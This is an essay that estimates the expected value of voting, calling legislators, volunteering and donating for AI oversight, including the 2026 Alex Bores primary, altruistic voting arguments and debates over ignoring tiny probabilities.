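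That's a large effect for something so cheap, but it is the effect of a whole campaign on one legislator's vote. To estimate what one caller does, suppose each legislator received 30 calls and each call contributed equally. One call then adds 0.4 points. Michigan's lower house has 110 members, so if the bill's chances are even, Ord's minimum for one member deciding the vote is 1 in 110. Assume, as with the president, a 10% chance that a state law on AI would bring the full reduction in risk. Then:

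p = 0.004 × 1/110 × 0.10 ≈ 1/275,000

With $130,000 at stake, the call is worth about 47 cents. That is more than 2,000 times the value of the average presidential vote, but a half-hour call or letter costs $15. The stake would have to be about 32 times larger for the call to be worth that much. A citizen who believed that the right law would cut her own chance of death by 32 percentage points would therefore have a selfish reason to call, but not to do 20 hours of research first.

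Several of these assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The first call might matter much more than the thirtieth, or legislators might ignore the subject until they have received many calls. Most legislators probably had less reason to resist an anti-bullying bill than they would have to resist an AI bill that a rich industry opposes. A bill also might never get a vote. Neyman explains in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that a bill in New York comes to a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers allow it, and that a call to an ordinary member does little for a bill the leaders are holding back.

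The case is much stronger for whoever organizes the calls. If every member of the Michigan house became 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, the bill would gain about 13 votes. In an evenly balanced contest, where any total is as likely as any other, this raises the chance of passage by about 12 points. With the same 10% for the remaining links, the organizer's p is 1.2%, or about 1 in 83, which is worth roughly $1,560 to her. She would come out ahead if she spent less than 52 hours on the campaign, but she would have to arrange 3,300 calls in that time.

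### Donating to Alex Bores

Alex Bores's 2026 congressional campaign shows what donations can do in a race where AI oversight was a central issue. As a member of the New York State Assembly, Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of large AI models to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents. In October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that whoever wins the primary wins the seat.

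On launch day, Neyman published an estimate of what a donation would achieve. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. He guessed that each extra vote would cost the campaign $300 in advertising. Another $300,000 would therefore bring 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance by 1.6 points, which is about $190,000 per point. But early money also attracts endorsements and discourages rivals, so Neyman counted launch-day donations as 2.5 times as valuable. He then reduced that value by 10% because strong fundraising might provoke more industry spending, and arrived at $85,000 per percentage point.

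These inputs are rough, as Neyman acknowledged. He started with a rule of thumb of $100 per vote, based partly on figures that experts mention casually, and tripled it for New York. *Epistemic spot check*, a reconstruction of his model, replaces most of the single figures with ranges. It gives a 50% chance that the true cost of a percentage point was between $36,000 and $380,000, compared with Neyman's own range of $40,000 to $170,000. The cost per vote accounts for more of the uncertainty than any other input.

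Neyman also guessed at the rest of the chain. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower existential risk by five percentage points. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of those decisions, and having Bores there might make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

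If existential catastrophe means death for the donor, electing Bores was worth $2,600 to each citizen ($13 million divided by 5,000), one-fiftieth of the $130,000 stake. The largest donation the law allowed for the primary was $3,500, which on launch day would have raised his chance of winning by about 0.04 points, a gain worth $1.07 to the donor. Even if a Bores victory had been certain to bring the full one-point reduction in risk, the donation would have been worth only $54 to the donor. Neyman recommended donating because of the benefits to everyone else, and by his numbers a selfish person has no reason to donate.

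By April 2026, a donation had even less effect. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%, but he now expected $3,500 to bring in about five votes, or $700 per vote, and to raise the chance of victory by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Far more money had come into the race than he had expected. Small donors to famous campaigns will often run into this problem, because the stakes that attract them also attract richer donors, whose money reduces the effect of each further dollar.

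Volunteering compared well with donating. Neyman guessed that phoning strangers or knocking on doors would win one vote per five to ten hours, while talking to acquaintances in the district might win one per hour. At that rate, someone with enough friends in Manhattan could win 20 votes in 20 hours and raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. That is a large effect for one private citizen to have on a congressional election, but on Neyman's estimate of what Bores would do in office, it was worth about $1 to the volunteer.

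Much of the new money came from super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on a race but can't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, a network that favors light regulation and whose biggest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Stan reports both figures. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks together in federal records. Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to support Bores's rival Micah Lasher, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

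Lasher won on June 23. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that he led Bores by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted. If turnout was about 90,000, as in recent primaries, the gap was about 3,600 votes. At $700 per vote, closing it would have cost about $2.5 million, or more than 700 maximum donations.

The defeat is consistent with Neyman's estimates, because a candidate with a 30% chance loses most of the time, and donations could still have had value when people gave them. But the result does expose a weak point in the argument for donating. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so electing Bores instead of him may matter much less than electing Bores instead of a typical member of Congress.

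The campaign may also have had effects that a calculation about winning leaves out. Neyman believed that Leading the Future mainly wanted to scare other politicians away from AI regulation by making an example of Bores, and that its attacks had helped him by bringing him press coverage. After the primary, the AI networks avoided competitive races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If so, donors to Bores may have gained something despite his defeat, but nobody has estimated how much of that gain any one donor caused.

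### Who can reach 1 in 217

The table compares the influence each action needs with the influence it seems to have. For the Bores campaign, his election counts as a 1 in 50 chance of better oversight, which gives the same $2,600 as Neyman's estimate.

| Action | Cost | Influence needed | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for president, US average in 2008 | $30 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 600 million |
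| Voting for president, closest states in 2016 | $30 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 10 million |
| Voting in the Bores primary | $30 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 3 million |
| One call to a state legislator | $15 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 275,000 |
| Giving Bores $3,500 on launch day | $3,500 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Persuading friends to vote for Bores | $600 | 1 in 217 | 1 in 125,000 |

Every estimate falls short of breaking even, the call by a factor of about 30 and the rest by factors of several hundred or more. The costs leave out the time it takes to learn which candidate or bill to support. Even if the guesses about what happens after an election were off by a factor of ten, no row would break even, and only the call would come close.

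Most of the people who plausibly reach 1 in 217 work close to the decision. With 20 hours of work, a legislative leader who can bring a bill to the floor may change its chances by far more than half a percentage point, and so may the committee member who drafts it or the governor's adviser who recommends signing it. A developer's employee who has evidence of a hidden danger might also reach 1 in 217. A few private citizens have the right connections. If someone has a 10% chance of persuading a legislator she knows, and that legislator has a 5% chance of determining whether better oversight comes about, her own chance of determining it is 1 in 200.

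Self-interest justifies little work even for these people. If Neyman was right about Bores, the protection against catastrophe from Bores's election was worth $2,600 to Bores himself, which pays for about 87 hours of work at $30 an hour. A member of Congress works that long in a couple of weeks. Members have a salary and other reasons to do the job, so they give up little by spending some of their hours on AI, while an ordinary citizen has to use her evenings.

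## Counting what everyone stands to lose

The calculations so far include only what one citizen can lose. On that basis, if her candidate was ten percentage points more likely to bring about better AI oversight, the average vote for president in 2008 was worth $0.0002 to her, while 20 hours of scrutiny cost $600. But a catastrophe would also kill her children, her neighbors and several billion strangers, and most people would care about those deaths too.

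Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* that a voter who cares about such people has about as much reason to vote in a large country as in a small one. Her chance of deciding an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people who gain if the better candidate wins rises with the size of the country. These effects cancel, so her vote does about as much good in either.

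### Why a larger electorate doesn't make a vote worthless

Edlin and colleagues start from the usual formula, U = pB − C, and split the benefit B into two parts. In slightly simplified notation:

B = s + αNb

Here, s is what the voter gains if her candidate wins, N is the number of people the election affects, and b is the average amount she thinks each of them would gain. The weight α is how much she cares about another person's welfare compared with her own. It is 0 for a selfish voter, while a voter with an α of 0.1 cares as much about a stranger gaining $10 as about gaining $1 herself.

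They write the chance of casting the deciding vote as p = K/n, where n is the number of voters and K depends on how close the race looks (about 10 for a close one). The expected benefit of voting is then:

pB = Ks/n + αKb × N/n

The first term shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows. The second depends on N/n, the number of people affected per voter. If a third of the population votes, N/n is about 3, regardless of the country's size.

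In their example, each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote, and electing the better one would be worth $10 to each citizen. With a million voters and three million citizens, the chance of deciding the election is about 1 in 120,000 and the total gain is $30 million, so a vote is worth $250 to the public. With 100 million voters and 300 million citizens, the chance is 1 in 12 million and the gain is $3 billion, so a vote is still worth $250. If α is 0.1, voting is worthwhile for anyone it costs less than $25.

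People who have a good reason to vote in a large election should therefore vote for what they think is best for everyone, because their own share of the gains and losses hardly affects the total. An 80-year-old who would lose from a delay in new medicines could still sensibly vote for the AI rules that cause it.

There is some evidence that voters think this way. Edlin and colleagues cite the 2001 British Election Study, in which 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups people care about, such as pensioners, but only 25% thought it was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. People may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, but turnout is harder to fake. It tends to be highest in national elections, where a single vote is least likely to decide the result. Concern for the number of people affected would explain this pattern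 better than selfishness would, although Edlin and colleagues concede that publicity could also explain it.

The argument is older than their paper. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) welcomed it as a proof of what he had asserted for years, including in a 1987 article. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) had made the same point in *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal answering writers who claimed that a utilitarian should ignore tiny chances and therefore had no reason to vote. He assumed a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election and a population of 200 million. The expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is then twice the benefit of that candidate's victory to the average American, so the vote is worth casting if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

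Parfit granted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he didn't think a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Some philosophers still hold that a rational person may ignore chances below some threshold, whatever is at stake. The calculations here assume that no chance is too small to count.

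Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, reduced the argument to two conditions that are together enough to make voting worthwhile for someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight:

1. The average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate is more than twice the cost of voting (b > 2C).
2. The chance of casting a decisive vote, d, is at least one divided by the number of citizens (d ≥ 1/N).

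The 2 is there because Barnett calls a vote decisive if it makes or breaks a tie. If a coin flip settles ties, such a vote raises the candidate's chance of winning by only ½. The expected benefit is therefore ½ × b × N × d. By the second condition, N × d is at least 1, so the benefit is at least ½b. By the first condition, ½b is more than C.

Barnett thinks real elections often meet both conditions. When he wrote, federal revenue was about $10,000 per US citizen per year, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 a year to each citizen, far more than it costs most people to vote. He also reworked Jason Brennan's example of a candidate worth $33 billion to the public. Brennan used the coin-flip model and valued a vote for this candidate at a tiny fraction of a penny, while Barnett's method values it at $134.92 or more.

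Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept most of this but doubt the second condition. Barnett assumes that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any smaller share. But suppose she is polling at 52%, and 4% of voters will vote however a religious leader tells them to on election day. She will probably end up near 52% or near 48%, and a tie is less likely than either. They show that such cases occur but don't claim to know how often.

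### The AI example with everyone included

In the running example, better oversight would lower each American's chance of death by one percentage point, which is worth $130,000 per person. For the average voter in 2008, the value of a vote to all 340 million Americans is:

$130,000 × 340,000,000 × 1/60,000,000 × 0.10 ≈ $74,000

This is 340 million times the selfish figure, because the only change is the number of people counted. A one-point reduction in the risk saves 3.4 million Americans in expectation, and her vote contributes about 1/176 of a life. If there is a 50% chance that developers would change their conduct and a 50% chance that the change would work, her vote is worth about $18,000.

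Liron and Enoch's doubt makes little difference here. The average benefit per citizen is $13,000 (ten percent of $130,000), so if Barnett's two conditions hold, a vote is worth at least $6,500. Even if a tie were ten times less likely than he assumes, the vote would still be worth $650, slightly more than the cost of 20 hours.

The argument works even if a voter cares only a little about strangers. An hour spent voting, which costs her $30, is justified if α, the weight she gives a stranger's life relative to her own, is at least about 1/2,500. The full 20 hours require an α of at least about 1/120.

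The philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that people are even that altruistic. He thinks a typical person values his own life thousands of times more than a stranger's, and maybe millions or billions of times more. Barnett quotes this view in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Voting*, and replies that people can be temporarily altruistic when they think about politics, even if they are selfish the rest of the time.

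The higher numbers are hard to believe. Someone who values her own life at $13 million and a stranger's at a millionth of that would pay no more than $13 to save the stranger, and plenty of people would pay more. "Thousands" is more plausible, and it is a problem for the argument because if α is 1/5,000, the vote is worth about $15 to her, half of what it costs.

She has more reason to vote if she also counts people abroad. An AI system that killed everyone would do so wherever its developer was based, so American oversight that lowered the risk of extinction would protect all eight billion people:

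$130,000 × 8,000,000,000 × 1/60,000,000 × 0.10 ≈ $1.7 million

This calculation values every life at the American figure and assumes that oversight protects everyone equally. The second assumption is reasonable for extinction but not for smaller disasters, such as an attack on American power stations.

People often care less about foreigners than about their compatriots, so Edlin and colleagues give a voter a separate α for each group. If her α is 1/100 for other Americans and 1/1,000 for foreigners, the benefit to Americans counts for about $740. The benefit to foreigners still counts for more, about $1,700, because there are so many more of them. Barnett notes that a utilitarian would also count future generations, which could raise the total enormously, depending on how many people will live if humanity survives.

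### Safe seats and donations

None of this helps a voter who has almost no chance of affecting the result. Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, cite an estimate that a voter in Washington, DC had a 1 in 240 trillion chance of deciding the 2020 presidential election. At those odds, the vote in the running example is worth 2 cents to all Americans together and 43 cents to the whole world. Barnett accepts the point and limits his argument to competitive elections. A public-spirited Washington resident who wants better AI oversight therefore has better ways to pursue it than voting for president.

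Brennan and Freiman also argue that voting can be a poor use of an altruist's time even when it does some good. They imagine a well-paid worker in Washington who could either spend an hour registering and voting or spend it earning $100 to give to an effective charity. In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman extends the argument to voters everywhere and writes that $50 given to the Seva Foundation can prevent one person from going blind. He thinks most people should move their time from politics to private giving.

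In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) defends this with a story about hundreds of children drowning in a lake. A volunteer can join a crew building a fence around the lake, or work as a lifeguard and save several children. With or without her, the crew will have either more than enough builders or too few. She should obviously be a lifeguard. But Freiman stipulates that her work on the fence makes no difference, whereas a voter in a competitive election has a small chance of making a very large one. He agrees that people should work on politics when that does the most good, so the disagreement is about how much good it does compared with the alternatives.

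The $74,000 is misleading in this comparison because it values lives at what Americans will pay to protect their own lives, and charities can save lives for much less. Freiman uses $5,000 as the price of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation. The table gives the equivalent price for political action in the running example, and its last row uses Neyman's launch-day estimates for the Alex Bores campaign.

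| Action | Cost | Cost per life, counting Americans | Cost per life, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a safe state (1 in a billion) | $30 | $88,000 | $3,750 |
| Average vote in 2008 | $30 | $5,300 | $225 |
| Average vote with 20 hours of scrutiny | $600 | $106,000 | $4,500 |
| Vote in the closest states in 2016 | $30 | $88 | $4 |
| Donation to Bores on launch day | $3,500 | $125 | $5 |

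If a citizen counts only the benefits of oversight to Americans, an hour spent on the average vote does about as much good as donating an hour's pay to buy malaria nets. Spending twenty hours scrutinizing AI developers to inform one average vote does far less good than donating twenty hours' pay, or $600. The comparison changes if she counts the benefits to everyone or lives in a swing state.

Saving a life for $5 by donating to Bores sounds too good to be true, and the figure depends on Neyman's guesses. If Neyman overestimated the effect of a donation by a factor of 40, malaria nets were the better choice for a donor who counted only Americans. For a donor who counted everyone, donating to Bores would still have been better than buying nets even if Neyman had overestimated its effect by a factor of 900.

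One of Freiman's readers replied in the comments that people who skip voting rarely work overtime and donate the money. If they would otherwise watch an hour of television, the average vote in the running example is clearly better. This is a good defense of ordinary voters, but a committed donor can still reasonably work overtime instead of voting.

### The chance of backing the wrong policy

A voter who can help 340 million people can also harm them. Let V be the good her vote does if she backs the right side, and q the chance that she is right. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct choice does good, the expected value of her vote is:

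qV − (1 − q)V = (2q − 1)V

With V at $74,000, a voter who is 60% likely to be right does an average of about $15,000 of good. At 50% her vote does no good on average, and at 40% it does an average of about $15,000 of harm.

*It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a blog post about effective altruism (the attempt to do as much good as possible with one's resources), argues that most voters should put the chance that their vote does good rather than harm at about 50%, because people usually support a party for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It also raises the question of whether, if voting for a Democrat is like giving $5,000 to charity, voting for a Republican is like stealing $5,000. According to Liron and Enoch, *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*, by Brennan and Freiman, raises the same worry about voter error.

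Barnett takes this worry seriously. He describes a survey where most people wanted higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, and most of those people then named a rate below the existing one. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by demanding tests that the law already requires. Barnett also cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that the people most active in politics tend to be the worst at explaining the other side's views.

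Chappell (2020), in *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis*, replies that a voter needs only a justified belief that one candidate is better on balance, not knowledge of how much better. Simple evidence, such as a candidate's open contempt for democratic institutions, can justify that belief. She can't foresee many of the effects of her choice, but unless she has a reason to think they favor one side, the chance that her candidate does unexpectedly well offsets the chance that he does unexpectedly badly.

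Chappell is right about the logic, but a voter still needs some reason to think she is more than 50% likely to be right. If the country divides evenly over an AI bill, half the voters are wrong, and they feel sure of themselves too, so confidence alone is weak evidence. Better evidence would include having predicted earlier developments in AI correctly or being able to state the opposing case in terms its supporters accept.

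The less she cares about others, the further above 50% her chance of being right must be. If she weighs every American's life equally with her own, she needs only a 50.4% chance of being right for one average vote to justify 20 hours of scrutiny. If her α is 1/10, she needs 54%. If it is 1/100, she needs 91%, which is hard to reach on a subject where experts disagree so widely.

The formula also assumes that the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit, which may be false for AI oversight. Strict rules in one country could slow its most careful developers and let careless ones elsewhere take the lead. A weak official test could give people false confidence in a dangerous system. Suppose oversight would lower the risk of death by one percentage point if it works but raise it by two if it backfires. A citizen who is 60% confident that it will work should then vote against it, because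 the expected harm of a vote in favor is $15,000. She should support it only if she is more than two-thirds confident that it will work.

Oversight can also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. If the delayed treatments would have prevented a tenth of ordinary deaths over a decade, as in the earlier calculation, the vote for oversight is worth about $26,000. If they would have prevented a quarter, the vote does $45,000 of harm. Counting everyone makes these losses 340 million times larger too, so an altruist has to take them as seriously as the danger of catastrophe.

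Another objection, from a commenter on Chappell's post, is that political victories provoke reactions. If a good president makes a bad successor more likely, a voter may have no idea which candidate is better in the long run. By the same reasoning, an unpopular AI law could discredit better ones later. Chappell answered that some policies provoke a backlash but many last, because people get used to them and come to like them. He saw little reason to expect a reaction as large as the original change.

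These objections count against some kinds of oversight more than others. A citizen might be 55% confident in a long moratorium on new AI systems and 80% confident in outside testing before release. If each would reduce the risk by one percentage point when it works and do equal harm when it doesn't, her vote for the moratorium is worth about $7,400 and her vote for testing about $44,000.

### What catastrophe adds

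Edlin and colleagues' argument doesn't require a catastrophe, since their example uses a benefit of $10 per person. 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* uses the federal budget to make the case for voting. The US government allocates about $17.5 trillion every four years, so a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election gives a voter influence over $1.75 million in expectation. Influence over spending isn't the same as benefit, but if the better candidate would spend the money 5% more effectively, as in Barnett's example, the gain is $875 billion, or about $2,600 per American.

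The table compares this with the AI example. Both cases use the average voter's 1 in 60 million chance and assume that she backs the right side.

| Weight on each other American (α) | Value of a vote for better federal spending | Value of a vote for better AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 1/1,000 | $15 | $74 |
| 1/100 | $146 | $740 |
| 1 | $15,000 | $74,000 |

The chance of catastrophe makes a vote about five times as valuable, while caring about other Americans as much as oneself makes it 340 million times as valuable. Whether voting is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a citizen cares about others, so a selfish citizen should ignore both issues and a thoroughly altruistic one has good reason to vote on either.

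An hour spent voting is worthwhile for someone with an α of at least about 1/490 if the federal budget is at stake, and at least about 1/2,500 in the AI example. The threat of catastrophe can change the decision only for people whose α falls between these thresholds. Someone who cares about a stranger a thousandth as much as about herself, for example, would stay home if only the budget were at stake but vote if AI oversight were. For 20 hours of scrutiny, the thresholds are about 1/24 and 1/120.

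Even this advantage depends on assuming that oversight would lower the risk of death by a full percentage point. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure of 0.056 points, the vote for AI oversight is worth about $4,100 to Americans, and a citizen who is confident about which candidate would spend federal money better has a stronger reason to vote on spending.

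## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

The $74,000 that an average vote is worth to all Americans comes from multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss. Many people distrust this kind of calculation, and their usual example of where it leads is Pascal's mugging. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes a stranger who promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension for a small sum of money. He is almost certainly lying. But someone who gives his story any chance above zero, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, ends up having to pay, because the stranger can raise his offer until the expected gain exceeds the price. Paying seems absurd, so critics conclude that tiny chances of huge payoffs shouldn't determine people's choices.

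### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

The objection that very small probabilities may be ignored is weak if it is aimed at the chance of an AI catastrophe. The median AI researcher puts that chance at 5% or 10%, and Kosonen calls 1 in 1,000 over the next century a very conservative estimate. The EPA regulates much smaller risks.

One citizen's chance of preventing the catastrophe is far smaller than the chance that it happens. In the running example, the average vote in 2008 had a 1 in 600 million chance of bringing about better oversight, which would lower the risk by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%. The vote therefore had a 1 in 60 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, roughly the chance of tossing 36 tails in a row and almost two billion times smaller than 3%. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about her work, Kosonen considers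 three arguments for ignoring threats to humanity's future because some probability is too small. She thinks the strongest is that one person is so unlikely to make a difference.

Even a chance this small differs from the mugging, because the estimates for a vote come from polls and past elections, while the victim has no evidence for the mugger's story. The mugger also has to keep raising the payoff, whereas voting and scrutiny can be worthwhile without counting trillions of future people. At a chance of 1 in 60 billion, an hour spent voting is worth its $30 if the voter considers the catastrophe at least as bad as 140,000 separate deaths. Twenty hours of scrutiny are worth their cost if she considers it at least as bad as 2.8 million.

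Kosonen also points out that a candidate wins if enough people vote for her, whereas however many people pay the mugger, they will almost certainly all get nothing, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't.

The case for some donations to AI safety does depend on future people. Kosonen imagines a donor with $10,000 who could save 2.5 lives by paying for malaria nets or lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. If she counts only the eight billion people alive today, the AI donation saves 0.8 lives in expectation, so she should buy the nets. The AI donation becomes the better choice if more than 25 billion people will live in the future. That would take only 265 years at a population of 11 billion, and it is a far smaller stake than a thousand quadrillion happy days.

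### Choosing a threshold

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019) defends a modern version of this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should do so no matter how much is at stake. According to Kosonen, Nicholas Smith claims only that a rational person is allowed to treat them as zero, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*

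Nobody has found a natural threshold below which probabilities may be ignored. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's daily risk of dying. Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen. He thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason.

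These choices matter a great deal for citizens:

| Action | Chance of bringing about better oversight | Chance of preventing the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An insider's 20 hours, just breaking even | 1 in 217 | 1 in 21,700 |
| Giving Alex Bores $3,500 on launch day | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| One call to a state legislator | 1 in 275,000 | 1 in 27.5 million |
| Average vote for president in 2008 | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 60 billion |
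| Vote for president in Washington, DC, in 2020 | 1 in 2.4 quadrillion | 1 in 240 quadrillion |

If the threshold applies to the chance of preventing the catastrophe, everyone in the table could ignore their influence under Buffon's threshold, and everyone except the insider could under Condorcet's. Under Monton's, only the voter in Washington could. But her chance of deciding the election was 1 in 240 trillion, which is above Monton's threshold, so whether she may ignore her influence depends on which of the two events the threshold applies to.

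A reader of the interview with Kosonen defends discounting from experience. As a child, the reader believed that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion, and would have tried hard not to move if they hadn't ignored small probabilities. The reader argues that people are bad at estimating such chances, so ignoring them is a good rule of thumb. This is reasonable for made-up numbers, but less convincing for the chance of deciding an election, which forecasters can estimate to within a factor of ten or so in a close state. Guesses about what a president would do for AI safety are much less reliable, but they are guesses of 10% or 50%, not one in a billion.

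### Dividing up the possibilities

Anyone who sets a threshold must also decide what counts as a single outcome. Suppose that AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone over the next century, spread evenly over its roughly 877,000 hours. The chance in any particular hour is about 1 in 29 million. Someone who applies Condorcet's threshold to each hour separately will ignore the risk in every hour, and so ignore a 3% chance of extinction. Kosonen calls it absurd to ignore a large risk this way, but finds no principled rule for how finely to divide the possibilities.

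She prefers a version called tail discounting. Someone who uses it ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a thin slice at each end, so dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change what they ignore. Near-term extinction probably isn't in either slice, because there is a real chance that the future will be better than extinction and a real chance that it will contain so much suffering that it is worse. One problem with tail discounting is that a clever trader could get someone who uses it to pay for things they could have kept for free.

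None of this gives the citizen a reason to ignore her influence. If she ignores only unlikely outcomes, the 3% chance of catastrophe stays in her calculation, and so does the difference between 3% and 3% minus one in 60 billion. To ignore that difference, she has to separate the few possible situations in which the catastrophe depends on her from those in which it happens, or doesn't, whatever she does, and then treat their probability as zero. Kosonen calls this state discounting.

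State discounting can lead people to choose an option that is worse in every way that matters. Kosonen gives an example with an unrealistically high threshold of just over 2%. Two space programs cost the same, and their results depend on which of four events occurs:

| Event | Probability | Humanity's lifespan under program 1 | Humanity's lifespan under program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
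| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Program 1 is never worse than program 2 and is much better if event B occurs. But someone who compares each program with doing nothing, and groups together situations with the same gain, ignores the 2% chance of five billion years under program 1 and the 1% chance under program 2. She is left with a 3% chance of two billion years under program 1 and a 4% chance under program 2, so she picks program 2.

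Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore improbable situations become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A citizen who used Condorcet's threshold would see no difference between calling a legislator and casting an average vote for president, although the call is more than 2,000 times as likely to prevent the catastrophe.

### What happens when everyone ignores a small chance

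Suppose that an asteroid will hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Ten million people each control a missile with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. If they all fire, the chance that at least one missile stops the asteroid is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

But if they all use Condorcet's threshold, each sees that firing has a negligible chance of helping and a small downside, so nobody fires. In this kind of collective defeat, people who all want the same thing and follow the same rule together bring about the disaster. Kosonen uses a similar case, without the numbers, to argue against people who think they can ignore their influence on existential risk.

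Something similar could happen with AI oversight. Suppose that 20 million people could each write a letter to Congress, and each letter would raise the chance of better oversight by one in a billion. If these effects add up, the letters would together raise that chance by two percentage points. If better oversight would lower each American's risk of death by one percentage point, the letters would save 68,000 Americans in expectation and take $300 million worth of time, or about $4,400 per life. An altruist who calculates the expected value of her own letter would get the same cost per life and may well decide to write. But if all 20 million people round one in a billion down to zero, none of them will write, and they will give up those 68,000 expected lives.

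A low enough threshold avoids this. If all eight billion people ignored a chance just under Monton's threshold, they would together give up at most a 1 in 250,000 chance. But a threshold that low wouldn't excuse a citizen who wants to stay home, since the probabilities for almost all the actions in the earlier table exceed it. Condorcet's threshold would excuse her, but people who followed it would also let the asteroid hit.

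Buffon's threshold is a problem even for one person acting alone. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death each day comes to about 3.6% a year, which a 56-year-old with children shouldn't ignore. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith both answer this kind of objection by requiring a person to consider similar choices together. She extends the idea to choices made by different people, so that nobody may ignore a small chance if the combined chance from everyone's choices is substantial.

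A commenter on an online *Summary* of Kosonen's paper asks why anyone should care about this collective chance, since people control only their own choices and someone who judges actions by their consequences should compare the results of the options she actually has. This is a fair criticism of the extension, but it doesn't justify a person in ignoring her own influence. Kosonen argues that if it is justified to consider everyone's choices together, a citizen can't ignore her share of a substantial chance, and if it isn't, people who discount small chances still face collective defeat. The commenter accepts the second possibility but doubts that it matters much, since nobody chooses what rule everyone else follows.

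None of this helps the catastrophe objection when citizens are self-interested. If all 20 million people write, each gains $2,600 in expectation (2% of her $130,000 stake) for $15 worth of time. But one person's letter adds only about a hundredth of a cent to her own expected gain, so each does better by leaving the writing to others. If they all do so, they end up worse off than if everyone had written, even though nobody ignored a small probability. Kosonen's extension only rules out rounding a citizen's chance down to zero, and even without rounding, her expected gain from writing is far less than $15.

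Evidential decision theory might change that result. Under this theory, a person judges an action partly by what it indicates about what similar people will do. If a citizen's decision to write is good evidence that others like her will write too, she can count the effect of their letters. To justify $15 of her time, her decision would have to indicate about 115,000 additional letters. That seems too many for a decision that most people make without knowing about one another. Most decision theorists also wouldn't let her count letters that she doesn't cause.

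### The devil's 50,000 trades

People who reject discounting small probabilities also face a difficulty. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems an excellent trade. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

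Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the final ticket seems far worse than the original. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory about uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, so that a large enough gain beats a sure thing however small the probability of getting it. It can be timid, so that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, justifies a slight fall in its probability. Or it can allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

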